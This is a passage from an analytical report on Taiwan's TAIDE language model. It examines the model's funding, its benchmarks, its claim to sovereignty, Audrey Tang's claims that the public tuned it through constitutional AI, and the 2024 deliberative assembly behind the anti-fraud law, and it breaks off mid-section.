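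A translation error would explain the number. Chinese counts large sums in units of 100 million, called *yi*, and translators sometimes render "two or three *yi*" as "two or three billion." The budget would then have been NT$200 million to NT$300 million, or about US$6.5 million to US$10 million, which fits the size of the team much better. This is an inference, and the council's accounts would settle the question. Until then, the larger figure is not reliable evidence that Taiwan has spent heavily on its own model.

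### How well it works and who uses it

The available comparisons come from the team or the council that funds it. On taide-bench, a 500-question test written by the team, the Llama 3 version scored 8.620 and GPT-3.5 scored 8.676, according to model card figures given in Featherless' *Llama3-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat-Alpha1* (2024). GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, was by then more than a year old. In November 2024 the council told the Control Yuan that an eight-billion-parameter TAIDE model came close to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on the five office tasks and was much more accurate than the Llama 3 model of the same size.

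Both results are plausible, since extra training on five tasks in one language should help with them. They do not show how TAIDE compares with the other systems people in Taiwan can now choose, such as the current ChatGPT or the larger Chinese open models. The tests also measure office work more than knowledge of Taiwan, which TAIDE was built to provide. A more useful test would ask TAIDE, the unmodified Gemma 3 and the strongest foreign models the questions that embarrassed Academia Sinica, along with several hundred like them. If unmodified models now answer questions about Taiwan well, training on local text can add less than it could in 2023.

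TAIDE was downloaded more than 6,000 times in the first half-month after its release in April 2024. Two years later, the models on its page together had about 4,200 downloads a month. Applications are more informative than downloads, because one download may serve many people or none. A team at the University of Tainan built a chatbot that schoolchildren use to practise Taiwanese Hokkien and English. National Chung Hsing University made "Divine Farmer TAIDE", which answers farming questions with citations. Its developers found the answers more detailed than those of an earlier version built on ChatGPT. They attributed this to the agriculture ministry reports in the new system's database, so the improvement may not have much to do with the model. Taiwan Business Bank uses TAIDE to help its staff look up the bank's own products.

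One figure shows developers choosing TAIDE over alternatives. In 2024 the digital ministry gave 60 companies and start-ups free use of a computing platform, and 22 of them chose TAIDE as the model to fine-tune. That is a respectable share, though companies that accept free computing from the government may also be more inclined to use its model.

Larger organisations have mostly chosen commercial services instead of TAIDE. The Control Yuan lists fifteen that had adopted leading ones, including the education ministry, a military hospital, TSMC, several financial companies, and MediaTek, which has its own models. Customers of these services don't need their own hardware or engineers, and some providers promise to cover copyright claims. The investigators warned that organisations rarely switch once they have built their work around one supplier, and that TAIDE could end up like the many government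 phone apps that nobody opens.

### Whether TAIDE counts as sovereign

TAIDE's makers reject the comparison with ChatGPT. Chang Chau-lyan told Taiwan Panorama that replacing ChatGPT "was never the idea", because TAIDE concentrates on its five tasks. Lee said in 2024 that the team had to play smart and not big, and the science council told the Control Yuan much the same. This is a reasonable defence of TAIDE's performance, since nobody should expect a team with 72 chips to match one with 24,000.

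A tool for summaries and letters fits less well with the other hopes of TAIDE's supporters. In Global Voices' account, Lee worried that young people might take to ERNIE Bot, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu, as they had to TikTok. He thought a democracy could not ban it, but with a Taiwanese engine "at least people have a choice". TAIDE is not much of an alternative to a general chatbot. Officials also justify it as a way to help Taiwan's culture survive, which would require people to use it widely.

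Whether TAIDE is sovereign depends largely on the definition. Chang Chung-hsin's strict definition requires the key technology, training, design, operation and data all to be free of foreign reliance or control. TAIDE does not meet it because it depends on Meta's and Google's weights and on chips that Nvidia designed. Very few countries would satisfy this definition. Japan has come closer with Fugaku-LLM, which its researchers trained from scratch on a supercomputer with Fujitsu's processors, but that model is also fairly small.

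Hou argued against building on a foreign company's pretrained model, telling the Control Yuan's experts' meeting that it is like teaching a foreign student, who keeps an accent however long the lessons last. Her argument has some merit. Chien Lee-feng, an adviser to the cabinet, has observed that ChatGPT's answers in Chinese follow its English sources, so a Taiwanese user may be gradually Americanised without noticing. TAIDE's developers can correct the problems they notice, but they cannot inspect the trillions of tokens that Meta and Google chose for pretraining.

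On the other side, APMIC, a Taiwanese company that adapts Google's Gemma, argues in *Pushing the Limits of Gemma 3* (2026) that sovereignty lies in being able to optimise and run global models independently. The paper advertises one of APMIC's products, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. A state that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running them on its own computers, where the foreign developer cannot switch them off. It can also retrain the model when it wants to, or move to another base model, as the TAIDE team did when it left Llama for Gemma. As deputy minister, Hou later took the view that the model should be replaceable, which is closer to APMIC's position than to her comparison with the foreign student.

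Open weights still come with conditions. TAIDE's Llama 3 version carries a licence named after both models. Speech AI Research Center tells users of its Taiwanese Hokkien model, *SARC-Taigi-LLM-27b* (2026), that Google's terms bind people who build on Gemma 3. The terms prohibit certain uses, and Google reserves the right to restrict anyone it reasonably believes has broken them. Google might find such a restriction hard to enforce on a ministry's own computer, but a Taiwanese company selling a product abroad would have to take it seriously.

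TAIDE depends on American companies most for its future models. If they stopped publishing weights, Taiwan could keep using the ones it had, but those would soon be outdated. It would then have to pretrain its own model, which two full-time engineers could not do, or choose from models published in other countries, including China. Taiwan therefore controls TAIDE's day-to-day use but depends on others to improve it. This control is useful to a hospital that does not want its records to leave the building. Focus Taiwan's description of TAIDE as "self-built" overstates what the team did, however, because being able to run a model is not the same as being able to build one.

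Democratic origin is an easier standard to meet. American companies made TAIDE's base models, the added text is Taiwanese, and the state's own computing centre supplied the machines. The one exception is that some of the text Meta and Google collected came from the mainland's censored internet. A model can thus come from democracies at nearly every stage without being under Taiwan's control, and politicians who call TAIDE sovereign AI often seem to mean only that it has democratic origins.

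Chang Chung-hsin doubts that the government should stake so much on a model. It can tell its agencies and schools to use TAIDE, but not anyone else, and most people will use whichever chatbot works best. He thinks an open "sovereign corpus", free for international companies to train on, might do more good. The text would reach the chatbots that Taiwanese people use, but only if foreign companies train on it and give it some weight. The current licence may put them off, since they would have to label whatever their models produced. A good corpus would also improve TAIDE, so Taiwan could pursue both. If money is short, though, the corpus should get priority because, unlike a fine-tuned model, it keeps its value when the base model changes.

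## The claim that the public tuned TAIDE

Audrey Tang has said repeatedly that TAIDE reflects the public's wishes as well as Taiwanese text, because its developers trained it on the results of the 2023 workshops. If that is right, TAIDE is the only case in Taiwan of democratic input going into a model that came mostly from democracies. Anthropic also had the public write principles for a model in 2023, and it published enough about the exercise for TAIDE to be judged against it. Almost all the evidence for the claim about TAIDE comes from Tang's own statements.

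### From a plan to a finished fact

In 2023, around the time of the workshops, Tang said the organisers planned to make a long transcript of the norms that participants agreed on and use it to train a constitutional AI model that behaved exactly as they wished. The model would then keep changing in response to new feedback.

The work had apparently begun by about November, when Britain held its AI summit. Tang said that the conversations had produced "some constitutional guidelines" for the science minister's language model and that "they're tuning it". In what seems to be the same conversation, Tang spoke of what would happen "once we have such a tuned model", so the tuning was not finished. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, also from late 2023, Tang told Vehbi Deger Turan of the institute that "we're now using the transcript of those videos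 to constitutionally align TAIDE". Turan asked whether this meant Anthropic's method, and Tang agreed and called the result "the people's AI".

In 2024 Tang told visitors that the workshops had "co-created" constitutional documents for TAIDE's training, and that they could already download "the pilot model" from Hugging Face. In a later speech, probably from 2025, Tang spoke of the work as complete, saying that "we actually tuned our sovereign model" with the hopes and fears of people in Taipei and Tainan. Most recently Tang has called TAIDE "collectively tuned by the Taiwanese people", while explaining how a citizens' assembly in 2024 used it to combine proposals.

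Credit for the tuning has thus expanded from the workshops' participants to the whole nation, although only a few hundred people took part. The accounts also differ on whether "we" or "they" did the work, and on what the participants produced. In late 2023 Tang told the Ministry of Digital Affairs' foreign visitors that the workshops were meant to formulate "our collective constitution", but later said that each city had produced a different one. A single model cannot follow two conflicting constitutions unless someone decides which principles to keep, and Tang has not explained who decided this for TAIDE.

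None of this makes the claim implausible. Tang was a minister at the time and, by Tang's account, worked closely with the science council's team. The council's head had also attended the Tainan workshop. Tang was in a good position to know what the team was doing, which is a reason to look for evidence.

### How constitutional AI works

Researchers at Anthropic published the method in December 2022. They wanted to train a model to avoid harmful answers without paying people to read and compare thousands of them.

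Suppose that a developer wanted to use one statement from the ministry's poll, that AI-generated content should label its sources. The training would run as follows:

1. *Principles.* The developer turns the statement into an instruction that can separate a better answer from a worse one, such as "Choose the answer that tells the reader where its information comes from."
2. *Self-critique and revision.* The model answers a question about, say, the end of martial law, and gives the year without a source. The developer's program then shows it the principle and asks it to criticise its answer and write a better one. In Anthropic's version the program draws a principle at random each time and may repeat the step several times. The developer fine-tunes the model on the final versions.
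3. *AI preference labels.* The fine-tuned model writes two answers, A and B, to each of many new questions. A judge model reads both, together with a principle, and picks one. The developer records how confident it was. If it gave A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, with the rest going to other words, the label for A is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.
4. *Reinforcement learning.* The developer trains another model, the preference model, to give every answer a score *r* that fits these labels. The training program then adjusts the main model's weights so that it writes answers with higher scores, and penalises it for drifting too far from its starting point.

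The scores and the labels are linked by a formula for the probability that A is better than B:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

With a label of 0.75, the penalty is smallest when A's score is about 1.1 higher than B's, because *P* is then 0.75. Thousands of such comparisons train the preference model to predict roughly which answers the principles favour. Anthropic's researchers combined these labels with human judgements of which answers were more helpful, since a model trained only to be harmless can learn to refuse nearly everything.

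The method works only with principles that help a judge choose between two answers, and much of what people said in 2023 was about other things. The left-hand column below lists five results from the Ministry of Digital Affairs' official report. The right-hand column contains invented principles that show how a developer might use those results.

| What voters or participants wanted | A principle a developer might write |
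|---|---|
| AI-generated content should label its sources (95% of voters) | Choose the answer that names its sources |
| Humans should make the final judgement (92% of voters) | Choose the answer that leaves the decision to the user |
| Standards for AI should take account of different cultures (88% of voters) | Choose the answer that does not assume one country's customs |
| The government should hold regular public hearings (Taipei) | None |
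| Finished works should carry a compulsory mark (Tainan) | None |

The first three could shape a chatbot, but they come from the online poll. The workshops' main recommendations, such as hearings, review committees and training courses, are instructions to governments, companies and schools. A transcript would contain more than the official report, including remarks about how chatbots ought to behave, but somebody would have to find those remarks and write them up as principles. Tang told Turan that people still had to do a lot of careful reading and summarising to prepare the transcripts. Whoever did that would have influenced the result at least as much as the moderators of the Uber poll influenced theirs.

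### Anthropic's experiment with 1,000 Americans

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project took all these steps in 2023 and reported the results that October. They recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, sex, income and region. Participants submitted 1,127 statements on Polis about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. Polis sorted the voters into two groups, but the groups agreed on most statements.

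The researchers turned the statements that both groups supported into principles for choosing between two answers. Anthropic published the resulting constitution, so anyone can compare it with the company's own. Anthropic estimated that the two shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what a model should do, while Anthropic's more often described what the model should avoid.

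Anthropic then trained two models in the same way, one on each constitution. This comparison matters most for TAIDE because the models were meant to differ only in their principles. They did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. They also reflected American political opinions to a similar degree.

The models differed in bias, with the one trained on the public's constitution showing less on all nine social characteristics tested, including age, disability and nationality. The test describes an ambiguous situation, such as a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi, and asks which of them had trouble with the phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a biased model picks the grandfather. Anthropic ran the evaluation itself on one pair of models, so the result is not strong evidence that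 public principles generally reduce bias, but it does show that they measurably changed a model's behaviour.

Tang has mentioned this result alongside the assemblies in Taiwan. Tang's summary that the people's constitution gave a model "equally capable, but even more fair" is accurate if "fair" refers to the test of bias. Tang also said that the principles of Anthropic's top researchers "pales in comparison with people's AI", which is an exaggeration, since the two models performed about the same on nearly everything except bias. The result is evidence about Anthropic's model, and it doesn't show whether anyone trained TAIDE in the same way or whether that would have had the same effect.

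Anthropic ran the best-documented experiment in public input, but public input has played only a small part in the models it has released. The only clause it is known to have taken from the experiment, for its Claude 3 models in 2024, was about being accessible to people with disabilities. Its own staff wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models.

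### What is on record for TAIDE

| | Anthropic, 2023 | TAIDE |
|---|---|---|
| People consulted | 1,002 adults, roughly representative | 95 workshop participants and 403 online voters |
| Written principles | Published | Mentioned by Tang, apparently unpublished |
| Model trained on them | Identified, for research | A "pilot model" that Tang did not name |
| Method | Described step by step | "Constitutional AI", with no details |
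| Comparison with a model trained without them | Published | Apparently none |

The Ministry of Digital Affairs' detailed official report on the workshops contains no constitution and does not mention TAIDE or the training of any model, even in its proposals for follow-up. The ministry's overview of the assemblies doesn't name TAIDE either.

The science council's side offers no better evidence. TAIDE's *Key Research and Development Activities Timeline*, which runs from April 2023 to February 2026, lists neither the deliberative workshops nor any later step that used their results. It does include minor events, such as the team's booth at a university conference on 18 August 2023, eight days before the Taipei workshop, and a workshop on 30 October to introduce central ministries to the model.

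The omission from the timeline is not conclusive, particularly as the timeline is unreliable in places. It dates the team's demonstration of a model built on Llama 2 to 14 June 2023, about a month before Meta released Llama 2. But Li's project page also leaves out public input when it lists TAIDE's distinctive features, which include an enlarged vocabulary, licensed data and an emphasis on Taiwanese culture. A model that citizens had helped to tune would have been rarer than any of these, so the team had reason to mention it.

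One way the public could have influenced TAIDE is through its training data. According to the team's model cards, it fine-tuned the first releases on about 128,000 sample conversations, which it had generated with its own Llama 2 models on subjects such as translation, programming and "Taiwanese values". The workshops could have contributed to the conversations on Taiwanese values, but the team does not appear to have explained where its idea of those values came from.

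No checkpoint, or saved version of the model, clearly matches Tang's "pilot model". TAIDE's page on Hugging Face lists twelve models, most named after the base model or their size. Two of those shown, e.1.1.0 and a.2.0.0, have only codes for names. The team last updated e.1.1.0, which has 13 billion parameters, on 15 March 2024, and a.2.0.0, which has seven billion, on 2 April. Either might be the pilot model. Tang may equally have meant the ordinary TAIDE that the council released on 15 April, which many people would have called a pilot at the time.

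The team's published tests measure how well TAIDE performs tasks, so they cannot show whether public input changed its answers. Testing that would require comparing TAIDE with a version trained in the same way but without the participants' principles. Comparing it with the original Llama would not be enough, because the two differ in vocabulary, training text and fine-tuning, any of which could explain a difference in their answers.

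The record of communication between the two agencies is also a reason for caution. The digital ministry did not know that the TAIDE team had left its 1,700 data sets unused, and the Control Yuan partly blamed the council for not telling it. The ministry might also not have known what happened to a list of principles.

### What Tang may have meant

The evidence is weakest for the most natural reading of Tang's recent speeches, which is that the TAIDE people can download today follows principles from the workshops. Documents are lacking, and there is also a technical difficulty because the council has released TAIDE on four base models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3). Fine-tuning one model does not change another, so the team would have had to tune each version separately, although it could have reused the same principles or sample conversations. According to its timeline, the team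 trained and tested the Llama 3 version within four days of Meta's release. That was enough time to reuse material it had already prepared, but hardly enough to work out again what the public wanted.

A separate, experimental version of TAIDE is more likely. It fits the phrase "pilot model" and Tang's enthusiasm for small models that communities tune for themselves. Tang often mentioned LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that needs little computing power. A language model's weights are arranged in large tables, and one in the smallest Llama 2 might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves that table unchanged, trains two much narrower ones and adds their product to it. If each is 16 numbers wide, the two contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent of the original. A ministry could train such an add-on without the council's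 supercomputer, and Tang's staff were already running a local model as a chatbot for their colleagues. The experiment was therefore feasible, but there is no record of the result.

Another possibility is that someone put the principles into a prompt, the text that a model reads before it answers. This would explain why there is no checkpoint. A page of principles would have fitted within the 4,096 tokens that Llama 2 can read at once, though a full transcript would not, since a day's talk at six tables must have run to hundreds of thousands of characters. However, Tang consistently spoke of tuning and training, and accepted Turan's comparison with Anthropic's method. A prompt would also have no effect on the copies of TAIDE that other people download, unless they added it themselves.

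Finally, the public's views may have gone into the tests that the digital ministry was designing for AI models. Tang said that the science council built TAIDE while the digital ministry worked on "assurance and democratizing". The ministry was setting up a centre to evaluate models, and Tang stressed that it was independent of TAIDE's developers and would test Llama and other models too. In a meeting transcribed by the ministry, Tang explained that computers could check some of the criteria automatically, and that the assemblies were about the others, which needed input from society. Tang's remark about "constitutional guidelines" for TAIDE came up in a discussion of this centre. This input could affect TAIDE indirectly if its developers changed the model to do better on the tests, but that would not amount to the public tuning it.

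The ministry collected people's views and intended to use them to train TAIDE, and in late 2023 Tang believed that this work was under way. There may have been a pilot. It is unknown whether any participant's opinion changed TAIDE's answers, so the claim that the model was "collectively tuned by the Taiwanese people" goes well beyond what anyone has shown.

Tang's own idea of sovereign AI sets a higher standard. Tang described it as "a reproducible process" through which language communities own their data and hold assemblies to decide how AI should enter their lives, which is more than a national model that speaks Taiwan's languages. By that definition, democratic input is part of what makes a model sovereign. But people can reproduce a process only if they can see its steps. A Hakka or Indigenous community that wanted to follow TAIDE's example could read Anthropic's constitution and learn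 how the company turned votes into principles. It could not do this with TAIDE's constitution, although the ministry published even its minister's conversations word for word.

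## The 2024 citizens' assembly on AI and false information, and the fraud law

Tang's claim that the Taiwanese people collectively tuned TAIDE comes from an account of a different event, an online assembly that the digital ministry held on 23 March 2024. In Tang's account, TAIDE combined proposals from 44 rooms into a package, which 85 per cent of participants agreed with and legislators of several parties supported. Within a year, advertisements impersonating famous people had fallen by 94 per cent. If this account is right, the assembly would be Taiwan's strongest case of democratic input, because people the government invited at random would have changed a national law within four months. The assembly took place and the law passed, but the ministry's own records support much less of a connection between them than Tang describes.

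### Scam advertisements before the assembly

By early 2024 legislators were blaming the digital ministry for a rise in fraud. Fraudsters bought advertisements on Facebook and Google that used the faces of well-known investors, and drew people into chat groups that promised quick profits. The Taipei Times reported that in the second half of 2023 the police asked social media companies to take down about 50,000 investment advertisements, 81 per cent of which impersonated stock market experts or financial advisers. Two weeks before the assembly, a legislator told Tang that fraud cases had risen from 29,500 in 2022 to about 38,000 in 2023, the ministry's first full year, according to the same newspaper.

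The government had already changed several laws. Parliament had set a maximum sentence of seven years for fraud committed with computer-generated images or voices (Shan, *Legislature passes stiffer jail, fine for deepfake fraud*). The criminal code and the law on investment advisers were among five laws that the Executive Yuan set out to amend under its 2023 anti-fraud plan (Executive Yuan, 2025). In an interview published by the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang said Taiwan's "investment scam law" did not fine Facebook but made it liable for victims' losses. Tang left the ministry two months before the new fraud law passed, so Tang was presumably referring to the 2023 amendment.

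Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *第11屆第1會期業務報告*, Tang's report to the parliament elected in January 2024, lists the ministry's own proposal to require digital signatures on online investment advertisements. A digital signature is a code that lets a platform check who sent a file and whether anyone has altered it.

### Recruiting and briefing 447 people

The ministry commissioned National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University to run the assembly as a *deliberative poll*, a method that Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab promotes. The organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information, let them discuss it and question experts, and then ask the same survey questions again. The second set of answers is an estimate of what the public would think if it had time to study the subject, whereas an ordinary poll records people's views on a question they may never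 have considered.

Recruitment began with 200,000 text messages sent to random mobile numbers from 111, the government's official sender number. Tang has described the message as a simple question about how people felt about information integrity (roughly, whether they can trust what they see online) and what the government should do. The text on Cofacts, a Taiwanese site where people check suspicious messages, invites people to sign up for the assembly and includes a link. Someone had evidently wondered whether it was a scam, and a volunteer replied that it was probably genuine.

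According to the official report, *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs received 1,760 valid replies, fewer than one for every 100 messages sent. It chose participants from the people who replied, matching the population by sex, age and region. On the day, 447 people attended both sessions, in 44 groups of about ten.

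The organisers then weighted the answers to correct the remaining imbalances, using a method called *raking*. Suppose women were 48 per cent of participants but 51 per cent of the population. Each woman's answers would count 51/48 ≈ 1.06 times, and each man's 49/52 ≈ 0.94 times. This may upset the balance of ages, so the software next adjusts for age, then for region, and repeats the cycle until all three match the population.

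Raking cannot correct for a characteristic that the organisers leave out. About 88 per cent of participants had a college degree or higher. The organisers wanted 53.6 per cent of the sample to be people who needed a computer or the internet at work, but the actual share was 92.7 per cent. They also recruited some digital professionals directly, through companies and online networks, so part of the sample was not random. Even so, the sample was a better cross-section than the 95 people at the 2023 workshops, most of whom had entered a contest.

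Seven scholars advised on the briefing material, which gave arguments for and against each proposal. Participants watched two videos of about four and a half minutes each and then talked on Stanford's platform, where software did most of a moderator's work. It kept a queue of speakers, limited their time, prompted quiet people to speak, guarded against offensive language and produced a live transcript. Participants rated the platform 8.12 out of 10 for letting members take part equally.

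Each group then chose two questions for a panel of experts. The organisers condensed these into ten concerns, including how Taiwan could enforce penalties against foreign companies and whether a fine would exceed the profit from breaking the rules. Both are good questions about a fraud law, although the assembly's official subject was false information of every kind.

### How opinions changed

Before and after the discussion, 436 people rated each proposal from 0 to 10. The organisers counted 6 or more as support, 5 as neutral and 4 or less as opposition. The ministry published the figures from after the discussion and most of the changes, and the earlier figures below are calculated from these.

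| Topic | Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation or government supervision | Platforms should bear primary responsibility | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| | The government should bear primary responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| | Platforms that misuse AI should pay heavy fines | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| | Harmful AI systems should stop until someone has reviewed them | 90.4% | 83.5% |
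| Analysing threats | Platforms should make users label AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| | Platforms should send corrections to people who saw false information | 88.8% | 82.1% |
| Maintaining integrity | AI systems should draw on diverse sources | 92.8% | 90.1% |
| | Platforms should suspend serious offenders | 91.8% | 86.9% |
| Raising standards | Platforms should disclose their algorithms | 83.1% | 55.6% |
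| | Users should have an easy way to report content and appeal | 90.3% | 81.9% |
| | An independent citizens' group should oversee fact-checking | 83.7% | 79.4% |

Support fell for nearly every proposal, though most still had more than 80 per cent support. This suggests the discussion made people more careful, since participants found the subject more complicated than they expected. The large drop on algorithms is the clearest effect of the day. The organisers don't explain it, but participants may have heard that disclosure could expose trade secrets or help swindlers evade detection.

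Two proposals gained support. The share who wanted platforms to use new technology to detect AI-generated content rose by 2.6 points to about 89 per cent. The average score for adding information integrity to the tests at the ministry's AI evaluation centre rose from 8.14 to 8.19. The organisers used a paired *t*-test, which divides the average change by its standard error:

*t* = *d* / (*s* / √*n*)

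Here *d* is the average change per person, *s* the standard deviation of those changes and *n* the number of people. If *s* were 2 points, a change of 0.05 among 436 people would give *t* ≈ 0.5, and researchers usually want a value of about 2 before they rule out chance. The ministry's summary does not give its *t* values, but the gain is probably too small to distinguish from chance.

The answers on the first topic do not settle who should bear primary responsibility, because people rated each proposal separately and never had to choose between them. More than 85 per cent wanted platforms to bear it and more than 86 per cent wanted the government to, so at least 71 per cent must have agreed with both.

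Other results are encouraging, if modest. On average, participants got about half a question more right after the discussion than before. The share who agreed with a statement of trust in the ministry rose by 9.2 points to 68.2 per cent, but this may partly reflect goodwill towards the ministry, which hosted and paid for the event.

### What the four companies promised

Unlike in 2023, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs planned in advance to present the results to people who could act on them. On 17 April Tang met representatives of Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the ministry published the transcript as *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*. Tang asked the companies to label generative AI and cite its sources, to suspend accounts that persistently posted deceptive content, and to put signatures or watermarks in AI-generated media.

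The companies mostly described things they were already doing. Anita Chen of Google said that YouTube had begun in March to require creators to disclose realistic AI-made videos, and that Google marked its AI-generated images with an invisible watermark. When Tang asked how long creators would have before penalties started, she promised to find out. Max Chen of Meta said his company was building tools to detect AI-generated content, but that such content was not necessarily harmful and Meta judged all posts by the same standards. Teddy Lee of OpenAI said its image generator attached data about an image's origin, and admitted that a screenshot could remove it. Microsoft's representative had technical problems, and the company answered in writing.

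Tang also wanted to test new models before the companies released them in Taiwan. Lee was willing to give the evaluation centre access through OpenAI's existing programme for researchers, but had to ask colleagues about anything more. Max Chen agreed to take the centre's standards to Meta's product teams. Anita Chen said Google preferred to provide documentation, and would only forward the request for early access. Microsoft declined to comment because it licensed its models from OpenAI.

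Tang concluded that "we have essentially two commitments", from OpenAI and Meta. In its official report, the ministry writes that the companies were all positive about submitting their models for evaluation, but the transcript contradicts this for Google and Microsoft. Tang told the companies plainly that this was not a regulator speaking, but they still had to answer the assembly's requests one by one on a public record, which is more than OpenAI did for the participants in its own programme.

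### From the assembly to the Act

The cabinet approved anti-fraud bills in May 2024, including one that would compel platforms to remove scam advertisements (Chin, *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams*). Parliament passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act on 12 July (Chung, *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*), and the president promulgated it on 31 July (Taiwan's Presidential Office, *總統府公報 第7734號*, 2024). Much of the act concerns banks, telephone companies and longer sentences, which the assembly did not discuss.

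The law's advertising provisions apply to large platforms. Under Article 27, the Ministry of Digital Affairs decides which platforms are covered, considering the risk that swindlers will use them and whether their monthly visitors exceed 5 per cent of the population, or about 1.2 million people. The ministry took this approach from Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023. Articles 30 and 31 cover what an advertisement must disclose and the checks on who places and pays for it. A platform that leaves a fraudulent advertisement up for more than 24 hours after the government notifies it faces a fine of up to NT$25 million, according to *Ministry unveils online fraud enforcement rules* (Shan, 2024).

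| Measure | Support in the assembly's published results | Before the assembly | In 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking advertisers' identity | No question reported | The ministry wanted signatures on investment advertisements | In the Act, for large platforms |
| Platforms' liability for victims' losses | No question reported | In the investment law, on Tang's account | In the Act, on Tang's account |
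| A deadline for removing scams | No question reported | A critic proposed one in April 2023 | In the Act: 24 hours |
| Fines for platforms | 85.5% | Not in the investment law, on Tang's account | In the Act: up to NT$25 million |
| Labels on AI-generated content | 89.7% | Companies were introducing their own | In the draft, for advertisements that show a person |
| Suspension of offenders | 86.9% | Companies had their own rules | In the bill, as Tang described it in May |

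Identity checks and liability, the measures that Tang most often credits to the assembly, have the clearest history before it. Google had been verifying advertisers worldwide since 2020. Reporters heard at an event with the Ministry of Digital Affairs that, from 2022, Google accepted financial advertisements in Taiwan only from organisations that a Taiwanese regulator had authorised. Fines, labels and suspension fit the assembly's results better. The ministry connects labels to public opinion by describing the draft's rule on deepfakes in advertisements as in line with public expectations.

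The connection is loose even there. On 17 April, less than four weeks after the assembly, Tang told the companies that an "upcoming anti-Fraud Act" would include some of the measures, so officials had probably begun drafting it before the participants met or soon after. The official report describes the results as corresponding to the draft, but doesn't claim that the cabinet changed any clause because of them. Comparing the bill with a version from before 23 March would show whether it did. The assembly's most likely effect was political, because it gave ministers evidence that most people wanted strict rules for platforms just as a parliament without a majority party had to vote on them. Legislators passed the bill about two months after the cabinet approved it, which supports Tang's claim that all three main parties helped pass it quickly.

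The law is also narrower than Tang suggests. The duties fall only on platforms above the threshold, whereas Tang has said that Taiwan became the first country to require identity checks for all online advertisements. A digital signature is not compulsory either. The Ministry of Digital Affairs lists eight ways to verify an advertiser remotely, including a one-time password, a bank account check and a video call.

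Tang's dates vary too. Tang has said the law started in January 2025, which may be when platforms had to comply. In the account of Tang's November 2024 Boston speech in *受邀出席波士頓全球論壇（Boston Global Forum）及順訪美加相關機構出國報告* (2025), a report by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, the assembly took place in 2023 and the law was in force from 1 January 2024, almost three months before the assembly was actually held. The official who took notes may have made that mistake.

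### The 85 per cent and the role of TAIDE

Tang's figure for agreement does not match any vote that the ministry published. In one speech, Tang said that three ideas "survived the final vote", that more than 85 per cent were happy with the bundle and that the others could live with it. The official report contains ratings of separate proposals but no vote on a bundle, and it does not indicate that anyone asked participants what they could live with. On the question about platforms' responsibility, for example, the 14.7 per cent who did not agree include both neutral and opposed participants.

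The number may come from that question. The ministry reports in its summary that 85 per cent of citizens wanted large platforms to regulate themselves better and take primary responsibility. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) also gives about 85 per cent for stronger self-regulation. If this is the source, Tang has presented support for self-regulation as support for a law that compels platforms to act. The figure could also be a rough average, since most proposals ended with 80 to 90 per cent support.

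Tang's account of the assembly's proposals has also changed. In April 2024 Tang presented its consensus as continued public participation, better detection of deceptive AI (with digital signatures as one example), and evaluation of the platforms. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' announcement, *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly for utilizing AI*, lists much the same outcomes. In later speeches Tang described the proposals as mandatory signatures, full liability for losses, and slower connections for platforms that refused to comply, and named TikTok in one version. Individual groups may well have suggested all of these, but the earlier account is better evidence of what the assembly as a whole supported.

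The claim about TAIDE has a similar problem. The science council first released the model on 15 April, about three weeks after the assembly. The claim could still be true, because a minister could have had an earlier copy, and the ministry's evaluation centre had begun testing the model by 17 April. Summarising is also one of TAIDE's five tasks. But the official report describes the software in detail and credits Stanford's platform, without mentioning TAIDE. Tang, explaining the process to the four companies, attributed the facilitation to a robot "aided by Stanford" and mentioned TAIDE only as a model that the 2023 workshops had helped to train.

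In a deliberative poll, participants rate the same proposals before and after they talk, so the organisers have to write the proposals in advance. A model could not have drawn those proposals from the discussions in the 44 rooms, because people had already voted on them that morning or the week before. TAIDE might have condensed the groups' questions into the ten concerns, or summarised transcripts afterwards, which would have been useful but less important. The early TAIDE could also process so little text at once that someone would have had to feed it each room's transcript in pieces.

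### The 94 per cent fall

Tang cites "official sources" for a 94 per cent fall in scam advertisements. The closest official figures come from the Ministry of Digital Affairs, which told parliament in a March 2025 report that investment scam advertisements had dropped by 93 per cent, from 77,484 in the worst week of 2024 to 5,282 a week in January 2025. Those impersonating a famous person had dropped by 98 per cent, from 38,139 to 902. Tang's figure lies between the two. But Tang has also applied it to impersonation scams themselves, which may not have fallen at the same rate as the advertisements.

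The Ministry of Digital Affairs counted the advertisements with scanning software that the National Institute of Cyber Security had developed for it, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Digital Affairs Will Use AI Techniques to Increase Detection Rates*. The fall may be smaller or less certain than it looks, for two reasons. First, a comparison with the worst week of a year will nearly always show an improvement. If a typical week in 2024 had half as many investment scams as the worst one, the fall would have been 86 per cent. Second, the software searches for keywords, and an official told the Taipei Times in June 2025 that the ministry had to keep retraining it because swindlers kept changing their methods. If the software missed some advertisements, they would seem to have disappeared.

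Other agencies measured something different and found smaller changes:

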